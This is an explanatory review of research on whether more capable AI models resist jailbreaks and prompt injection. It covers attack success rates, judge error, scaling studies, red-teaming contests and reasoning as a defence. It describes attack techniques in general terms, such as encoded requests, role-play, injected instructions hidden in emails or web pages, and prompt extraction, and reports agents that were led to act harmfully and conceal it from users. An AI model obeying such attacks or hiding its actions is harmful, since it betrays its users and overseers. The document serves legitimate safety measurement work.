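# Does rapid AI development erode jailbreak resistance and safety defences?

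## What are jailbreaks and safety defences, and how is resistance measured?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests for things like nerve-agent recipes or ransomware. They also add filters and monitoring in case the training fails. Together, these measures are called safeguards, or defences. Attackers look for ways past them, and so do researchers who want to find the weaknesses first.

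Getting one harmful reply out of a chatbot counts as a jailbreak, but it usually doesn't help an attacker much. Making a pathogen or breaking into a bank takes many steps, and someone who needs an AI's help with that will have dozens of questions, including some about why the last step went wrong. Researchers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who heads the team that attacks models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps working. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, plans its biology defences on the assumption that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about one reply slipping past one defence (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

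The threshold for "most harmful requests" is a matter of choice. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, sets it at 75% of the requests in a domain. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks something the filters block only out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours.

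### The layers of defence

Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. The industry responds by layering several imperfect defences.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of such requests, some invented and some from real traffic, together with safe ways to respond. A model that declines a plain question may still answer it when the question is put in an unusual format. Adversarial training addresses this weakness: the developer collects attacks that succeeded and trains the model on them until they stop working. The risk is that the model learns to resist only those attacks. For this reason, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, against a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that had not been used in training.

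Safety classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that read the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and block the exchange if it looks harmful. Developers can adjust how readily the classifiers block requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for its model Claude Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier and then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to let benign work through. A developer can always raise resistance by refusing more innocent requests, so a resistance figure is incomplete without a rate of false refusals.

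A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking steps over several sessions. Account monitoring is meant to catch such projects. OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, bans offenders, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high risk.

Finally, developers patch jailbreaks they learn about. In June 2026 Anthropic learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Within weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding work. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Patching also works only while the developer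 runs the model, so it doesn't protect open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

How well the stack protects a model depends on whether its layers miss the same attacks. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second layer adds nothing. This is why OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its biology classifiers. A tester can attack the whole stack or the bare model, so there are at least two ways to measure a model's resistance. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra are for the bare model, with the production classifiers switched off.

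### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked requests that end in the forbidden behaviour under a stated attack and number of tries. A tester takes, say, 50 harmful requests, runs the attack on each, and has a judge (a person, a word filter or another AI model) decide whether the reply counts as a success. If the test allows several tries per request, the request normally counts as a success if any one of them works, so the share of individual tries that succeed can be far lower than the attack success rate.

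The choice of judge alone can reverse how an attack ranks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models. One attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, with a judge that only checks for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, with an AI judge that assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers examined 50 of one model's replies to this attack and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

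Even a decent judge can make two equally safe models look different. Write α for the true success rate. A judge that catches a fraction TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of failures will report, on average,

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models have the same true jailbreak success rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one model, but catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the other. The same problem could distort comparisons between old and new models, since the two may well write in different styles.

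The requests can also be poor tests of resistance. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity from a published test set, and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them.

A success rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers an attacker gets or the effort needed to get them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, researchers trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths, so that they could check the jailbroken replies. The jailbreaks worked, but accuracy fell by up to 92%, and a success rate counts those wrong answers as successes. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models improve, so it isn't a reliable defence. On effort, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query counts as much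 as one that used the entire budget.

### Why a low rate is not security

Take an attack that works 2% of the time. That looks like a defence that holds 98% of the time, which sounds rather good. But nothing stops the attacker from trying again. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

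An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can still be likely to succeed over many tries. If K tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 100 tries, halving p from 2% to 1% only lowers that chance from 87% to 63%. To lower it to 5%, the developer would have to reduce p to about 0.05%, or one in two thousand.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without using a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. When they asked for 100 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, the stricter judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these successes may be judge errors, because more replies also mean more chances for the judge to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies will flag at least one in 63% of batches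 of 100 harmless replies.

The number of tries can also affect which attack looks best. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% was based on 392 replies per request, and the 31% on one. A request that gets a harmful reply only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

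Independence is a strong assumption, though. An average success rate of 2% could mean that each try has a 2% chance of working on any request, in which case 100 tries break 87% of requests. It could also mean that 2% of requests always work and the others never do, in which case 100 tries break only 2% and more tries don't help. Real models lie in between. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success grows slowly with the number of samples when the prompt contains no adversarial text, and exponentially when it does. A human attacker also learns from failures, which makes later tries better than earlier ones. But each failed try on a monitored service gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. The most informative result is a curve of success against number of tries. OpenAI now publishes one for multi-turn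 attacks, in which the model passes at n tries only if it resists every one.

### Expert hours and dollars

Two other measures are based on effort. The first is the time a skilled attacker needs to build a working universal jailbreak. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which one model took 10 minutes and another, released six months later, took over 7 hours. This measure is easy to understand and covers the whole stack of defences, but Davies, whose team produced the figures, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The 10-minute figure was low because a public attack already existed, so it partly reflects what was available online. The time also depends on the testers' access. For one round of tests, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, a view of its safety monitors' reasoning, and the option of turning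 some protections off, none of which an ordinary criminal would have. Davies also says that the team has answered each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, so the time could stay the same for several years even if the defences improved greatly. Times can't be compared across domains either, so the seven hours for biology can't be set against the six hours or so that The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports for getting hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

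The other measure is the average amount of money an attacker would spend searching for a universal jailbreak before finding one. Timm and colleagues ran this search with 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques, which they screened in stages on 8 harmful requests per domain, then 24, then 72. Where the search found no universal jailbreak, they give a statistical lower bound on the cost. This measure is more repeatable than hours because it doesn't depend on human skill, and it allows a direct comparison between companies. Costs ranged from $58 to more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

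The price still applies to only one method of searching for jailbreaks. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and the search leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often the powerful ones. On the two weaker models, an experienced human who picked the combinations by hand found far more universal jailbreaks than the random search did. The automated judge also missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, and nobody checked whether the models' answers were accurate.

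None of these measures captures how much harm a successful jailbreak would do. In the Amazon case, for example, the US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of the bypass, although Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. It scores how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that led a model to a famous software flaw would have scored as serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score zero today.

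### What "erosion" could mean

People who say that rapid progress erodes defences run together three claims, which call for different evidence.

One claim is that a newer model is easier to break than an older one when the developer puts equal effort into defending both. Testing this requires comparing models of different ability that have had the same refusal training, using the same attack, number of tries and judge. Commercial releases are poor evidence because each new model comes with new defences. OpenAI also acknowledges that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly.

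Studies also define "more capable" in different ways. Some use parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. *Risk Under Pressure* does this when it measures the attacker's effort in computation. Others use a benchmark score, often on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Testers of AI agents tend to use the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. These three measures can rank models differently, since a small recent model can outscore a large old one.

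A different claim is that defences are improving, but more slowly than the potential harm from a jailbroken model is growing. Deployed models are the right evidence for this claim, but a rising resistance score isn't enough to settle it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Taken at face value, failures fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly fivefold. But Astra is also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. If a successful jailbreak of Astra could do ten times the damage, the expected harm per attempt has roughly doubled. The true multiple is hard to estimate, and doing so requires studies of what people can accomplish with a jailbroken model.

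Progress might also spread capability to models that have no defences. This could happen even if the leading companies' safeguards were flawless, because attackers would use other models. The relevant evidence is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, how fast the cost of building a model of a given ability falls, and whether any protection survives once outsiders can alter the parameters. Jailbreak tests provide little evidence about this risk. The UK AI Security Institute expects the cost of building these models to keep falling, and sees strong defences on the leading models as a way to gain time. The adaptation buffer is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming cheap and widely available. Societies can use this time to prepare.

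## Do larger and more capable models resist jailbreaks better on their own?

There are decent arguments both ways. Many jailbreaks are fairly crude tricks, and a smarter model ought to see through more of them. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people expected models to become smart enough to understand what a user was trying to do, and that nobody would then be able to get harmful help from them. But every skill a model gains gives users another way to make a harmful request, and the developer's safety training may not cover that skill. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, asks whether the first models able to cause large-scale harm will still fall for simple jailbreaks, and thinks the answer is far from obvious.

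The dispute is about what size or ability adds when developers put equal effort into defence.

### Why more ability could open more ways in

The pessimistic argument got its standard form from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who gave two reasons why safety training fails.

One cause of successful jailbreaks is known as competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against the other two. Making the model larger doesn't remove the conflict, because the conflict comes from what the training rewards. The training recipe behind GPT-4, for example, penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text, so even the safety stage had to balance safety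 against other aims.

The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general skills during pretraining, from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers. It may be able to read an unusual encoding, for example, without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it. Unless safety training broadens too, this problem should get worse as models improve.

Wei and colleagues saw both effects when they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the larger GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. When the requests were encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and mostly failed to understand the rest, while GPT-4 understood them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Role-play attacks worked better on the smaller model. The most effective one succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

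OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, which suggests that more capable models handle ordinary requests better. But an attacker who could try 28 methods, and needed only one to work, got harmful answers to all 32 requests from both models. The attacker also succeeded on all 32 with Anthropic's Claude v1.3, even though that model resisted almost all role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them.

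This is weak evidence about size because the two models also differed in their safety training. Both were closed, so Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly. Their practical argument for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, has held up better. For example, a filter can't block a harmful request written in an encoding it can't read. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it can converse with the attacker in a language that its weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

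### Changing the size and nothing else

To isolate the effect of size, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The models they tested ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. The researchers repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5, a newer family, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

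In most of the tests, Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers, which read a text and choose between two labels, rather than sending them harmful requests. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer. The Qwen2.5 models did only the first four. Using classifiers avoids the trouble with judges, because an attack succeeds if it changes the model's label from right to wrong. Items that the model got wrong before the attack don't count, so a model can't look fragile merely because it is bad at the task. Even the smallest Pythia model scored at least 86% on four of the six tasks before any attack.

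All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. One kept trying random strings. The other two searched for strings that worked, and one of these used the model's internals.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack that used the model's internals succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more resistant on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam and not clearly on helpfulness.

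Even where size helped, models had to be much larger to become substantially more resistant. Gleave, who worked on the study, described an earlier round of the Pythia results as "a mess". In that round, the attack success rate on spam fell from around 90% to 10% across the full range of model sizes, a thousandfold increase in parameters.

The exception was the one task that resembled jailbreaking. In that task, Howe and colleagues gave harmful questions to the safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, and an AI judge decided whether the attacked model answered. Resistance rose steadily with model size. The researchers think this is because larger models benefit more from the same safety training.

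That explanation is plausible, but the task can't establish it. It covers one family of models, and Alibaba, the developer, hasn't published enough about the training to show that every size was trained the same way. The smallest model also refused only about 56% of the harmful questions before any attack, against 98% for the largest. The comparison of attacks counts only questions a model had already refused, so the smallest model's result reflects only the questions it refused most readily.

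Howe and colleagues' own adversarial training provides better evidence. In each round they attacked the classifier, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and accuracy on ordinary texts mostly held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but they still needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process in a larger model. Large and small models improved at about the same rate, so the larger models' lead didn't grow as training went on.

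Larger models did have an advantage when the attack changed slightly. After training against strings at the very end of a text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance when the string appeared near the end, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. But no model of any size reliably resisted strings at the start. This fits Wei and colleagues' concern about inputs outside the safety training, and suggests that scale reduces the problem without solving it.

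### The offence-defence slope

More computation also helps the attacker. Write ρ for the attack success rate and κ for the computation spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues found that the results lay close to

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b,

where a and b depend on the model, the task and the attack. While ρ is small, this means that the success rate grows roughly as κ to the power a. If a is 1, for instance, an attacker who doubles the computation goes from a 1% success rate to about 2%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra effort bought the attacker less, but there were exceptions.

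What happens when both sides spend more? Howe and colleagues plotted the computation a defender spends on adversarial training along the horizontal axis, and the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate up the vertical one. Both axes are logarithmic, so that each equal step is a multiplication by the same amount. For a given model size the points lie near a straight line, and the slope of that line shows how much dearer the attack gets as the defender spends more. If D is the defender's computation, A the attacker's and s the slope, then

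A = C × D^s,

where C is a constant for that model.

If a defender multiplies spending by k, the attacker must therefore multiply spending by k^s to keep the same success rate, where s is the slope. With a slope of 1, the attacker must double spending when the defender doubles it. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker only has to double spending when the defender quadruples it, because 4^0.5 = 2. At that slope, the defender would have to spend a hundred times as much to make the attack ten times as expensive.

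Every slope Howe and colleagues measured in this comparison was below 1, so at any fixed model size, the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training.

C matters as well as the slope, because it can change too. As the models got larger, the lines moved up and to the left, which means that an attack took more compute for a given amount of defence. If that continues far enough, a large adversarially trained model will take more compute to attack than to defend. This is far from certain, because it assumes the trend continues beyond the largest model on the chart. Part of the rise also comes from the compute needed to run a bigger model, since all three attacks query the target at every step. An attacker who can develop an attack on a smaller model and reuse it on a larger one avoids much of that extra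 compute.

The slope also doesn't show which side uses more computation in total. A developer does adversarial training once to protect every user, whereas the attacker's figure is the computation needed to attack a single input. If the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, which also has to be found only once, this comparison makes the defender's position look better than it is. In his 2024 talk, Gleave said that defence needed orders of magnitude more computation than attack, although the leading developers can afford a great deal of it. He also thought that increasing model size left the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged, because larger models are harder to exploit but more rewarding to attackers who succeed.

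### How far can small classifiers stand in for frontier models?

The models Howe and colleagues tested are fairly good proxies for safety classifiers, which do the same kind of job. The results are therefore directly relevant to how safety classifiers might fail.

The spam-filter results tell us less about a chatbot than about the filter protecting it. A spam classifier has one job, so there are no competing objectives for an attacker to exploit. It also has no extra skills, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot becomes easier to attack when it learns, for example, a new language. The experiment therefore leaves out much of why pessimists expect capable models to be more vulnerable, and its mixed results on size may overstate how well larger models resist attacks.

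The attacks also differ. Most people who attack a commercial service write in ordinary language and adjust to the replies, rather than using access to the model's internals to search for a string that fools the model on one particular text. Gleave guesses that scale will affect these two kinds of attack differently. He expects that enough adversarial training could eliminate attacks that rely on odd strings, but attacks resembling social engineering could get worse, because more capable models pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data.

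The experiment may be unfair to the defender in other respects. It tested only a basic form of adversarial training, and Howe and colleagues say that more efficient methods could change the slopes. Companies also combine adversarial training with other defences. I would put very little weight on the predicted crossover and most on the finding about training examples, which doesn't depend on guesses about frontier models' total budgets.

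### Which safety tests improve as models do?

Real chat models have the missing skills and conflicts, but comparisons between them are less controlled. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied 26 of them in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test. They repeated the analysis with the amount of computation used in training in place of the capability score.

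| Test of resistance | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (tricky questions about what a text implies) | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading edits) | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ (the same, with stronger attacks) | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by an AI attacker | −42.8% | −22.5% |
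| Jailbreaks using machine-optimised strings | −28.4% | −9.2% |

The older tests, in the top half of the table, measure whether a model gets the right answer when someone has made the text confusing. Smarter models do, much as the optimists would expect. But a jailbreak can succeed even when the model understands the request, and capability didn't help against jailbreaks of that kind.

The negative correlations are too weak to show that greater capability reduces jailbreak resistance. With 26 models, correlations of around 30% in either direction can easily arise by chance. The least capable models may also have looked safer than they were because they couldn't produce a usable harmful answer.

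More broadly, Ren and colleagues reported that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher scores on those tests as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". An improved score on an older robustness test is therefore poor evidence of better jailbreak resistance.

Later comparisons haven't found a dependable benefit from size either. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that larger models were more vulnerable to some automated attacks. This effect was weaker in the GPT models, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that size didn't predict resistance and that the models' ranking depended on how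 the researchers measured success. One defence, which rewords the user's input, cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the similarly sized Mistral-7B, the rate was 50% without the defence and 60% with it, though the Mistral figures come from a simple rule-based judge and are provisional.

### What human attackers found

The best-known figure on this question comes from a contest that Gray Swan held with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan is a company that runs public competitions to break AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes.

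The models worked as agents that could take actions with simulated tools, in 44 scenarios with rules they had to follow. For example, a contestant might try to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Contestants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read (indirect prompt injection). They didn't know which model they were attacking. An AI judge made the initial rulings, and human experts heard appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules in every scenario.

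The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. Each model's resistance to these attacks could then be compared with its score on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. The UK AI Security Institute reports an R² of 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

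More capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly better, but the trend was little help in predicting how a particular model would do. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on benchmarks, without a matching gain in resistance. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

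An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the calculation used all 19 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.17 to 0.67. The contest results therefore don't rule out a moderate benefit from capability, but they make it hard to believe that capability is the main difference between well-defended and badly defended models.

Davies and the UK AI Security Institute think jailbreak resistance depends mainly on how much effort developers put into it. Davies contrasts the gentle slope in the contest data with a fortyfold rise in the time experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. He attributes that rise to companies' investment in filters and training. The R² can't prove that effort is the cause, since it shows only how much variation capability leaves unexplained. The evidence for effort comes from the institute's experience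 of testing these systems alongside their developers, which is good evidence but hard for outsiders to check.

The contest provides less direct evidence about jailbreaks than about resistance to manipulation in general, because many of the goals involved breaking a shop's or a clinic's rules, not obtaining dangerous knowledge. Indirect attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email, worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. A model could follow hidden instructions and still refuse to help with a nerve agent.

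*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same limitation, reports on 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 newer models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, conceal it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and again correlated only weakly with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable despite being the easiest to attack.

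*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that attacks which beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare. Some models do seem harder to manipulate in general, but they aren't reliably the most capable ones.

Comparing models from a single developer removes some of the differences in effort. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from July 2026 for a prompt-injection test in which the attacker gets up to 15 attempts:

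| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models and also the most resistant, with less than half of Luna's failure rate. This fits the idea that larger models learn more from the same safety training, although OpenAI may not have trained all three the same way. The gap between developers is much wider, with attackers succeeding ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5. Sol was also barely more resistant than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced.

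## Does longer reasoning before answering make a model harder to jailbreak?

Developers can make a model more capable without making it larger by letting it work longer on each answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a model trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to write a long chain of thought before it responds. The computation a model uses for this reasoning is called inference-time compute.

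Reasoning before answering should help a model resist jailbreaks. A model that answers at once has to recognise a disguised request immediately, while one that reasons first can decode the request, recall the rule that applies and check a draft answer before the user sees it.

But building a reasoning model also involves extra training, which may weaken the model's earlier training to refuse harmful requests. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training therefore shows the combined effect of the extra training and the reasoning itself. Researchers can isolate the effect of reasoning by varying how much a single finished model reasons before it answers.

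### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model must infer the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the rules and training it to reason about them before answering.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives the model prompts along with the safety rules relevant to each, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A scoring model with access to the rules filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the scoring model rates highly.

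In OpenAI's published example, a user sends o1 an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the request, identifies it as an attempt to get around its rules, works through the relevant policy and refuses. Encoding was one of the jailbreak methods that had worked on GPT-4.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differed in training as well as in reasoning length, so the comparison can't show how much the longer reasoning contributed.

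The method also seems to work less well on small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used reasoning written by larger models to train six small ones. The small models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers. Many requests that drew an unsafe reply on a single try drew safe replies more than half the time when sampled eight times. A defender can therefore generate eight replies and choose the one that looks safest, which cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets. But an attacker, who needs only one unsafe reply, can also repeat the request.

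### Changing only the amount of thinking

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner test at OpenAI. They varied how much reasoning they asked for from two finished models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without doing any adversarial training.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In the maths tasks, the model had to solve a problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled and used to try to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In a browsing task, the attacker planted instructions on a web page to make the model output a codeword. Other tasks involved following unambiguous rules and labelling confusing images. Some attacks used very long prompts, some used an AI attacker that learned from its failures over as many as 25 tries, and some used access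 to the model's internals.

On the maths tasks, attackers who put in more effort succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of effort, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The browsing attack's success rate also fell to zero in most settings. In a few cases success rose before it fell, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

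These gains are much more consistent than those Howe and colleagues found from increasing model size alone. A developer runs adversarial training once, but longer reasoning takes extra compute for every answer, including answers to harmless questions. The developer can, however, reserve the longest reasoning for risky settings.

### Why harmful requests are harder

The results for harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies. Resistance improved almost steadily as the model reasoned for longer. But when an AI attacker could reword requests freely, it succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning.

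The researchers blame ambiguity in the policy. An attacker can remove the harmful intent from a request and ask for general information on the same subject. OpenAI's policy may allow the model to answer, but the automated grader compares the answer with the original harmful request and can count it as a successful attack. Some of the recorded successes therefore reflect disagreement about what the model should refuse.

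Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't fill gaps in it. This seriously limits longer reasoning as a jailbreak defence, because a lot of information that would help an attacker also has legitimate uses.

They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other levels.

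| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Reasoning made o1-preview harder to jailbreak. The highest level took about twice as many attempts as the lowest, though with only 20 successes per level, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to nearly 4. Even at the highest level, about 4.4% of attempts succeeded, far above the near-zero rates on maths. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success.

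Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attack designed to make the model think less worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning, but attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in the typical case. This held at all but the lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because the model was stuck in an unproductive loop. Jailbreaks may also disrupt reasoning, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that jailbroken models lose more accuracy on tasks that need more reasoning.

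### When the attacker can read the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought from users, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue.

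When they judged only the final answer, their results resembled OpenAI's. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. Its resistance to prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions, rose from around 60% to 80%. In both tests the prompt stated the rule to follow, so the model had something clear to apply when reasoning. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, stayed at around 70%.

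The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. Resistance to extraction fell by roughly 60%. The models' resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

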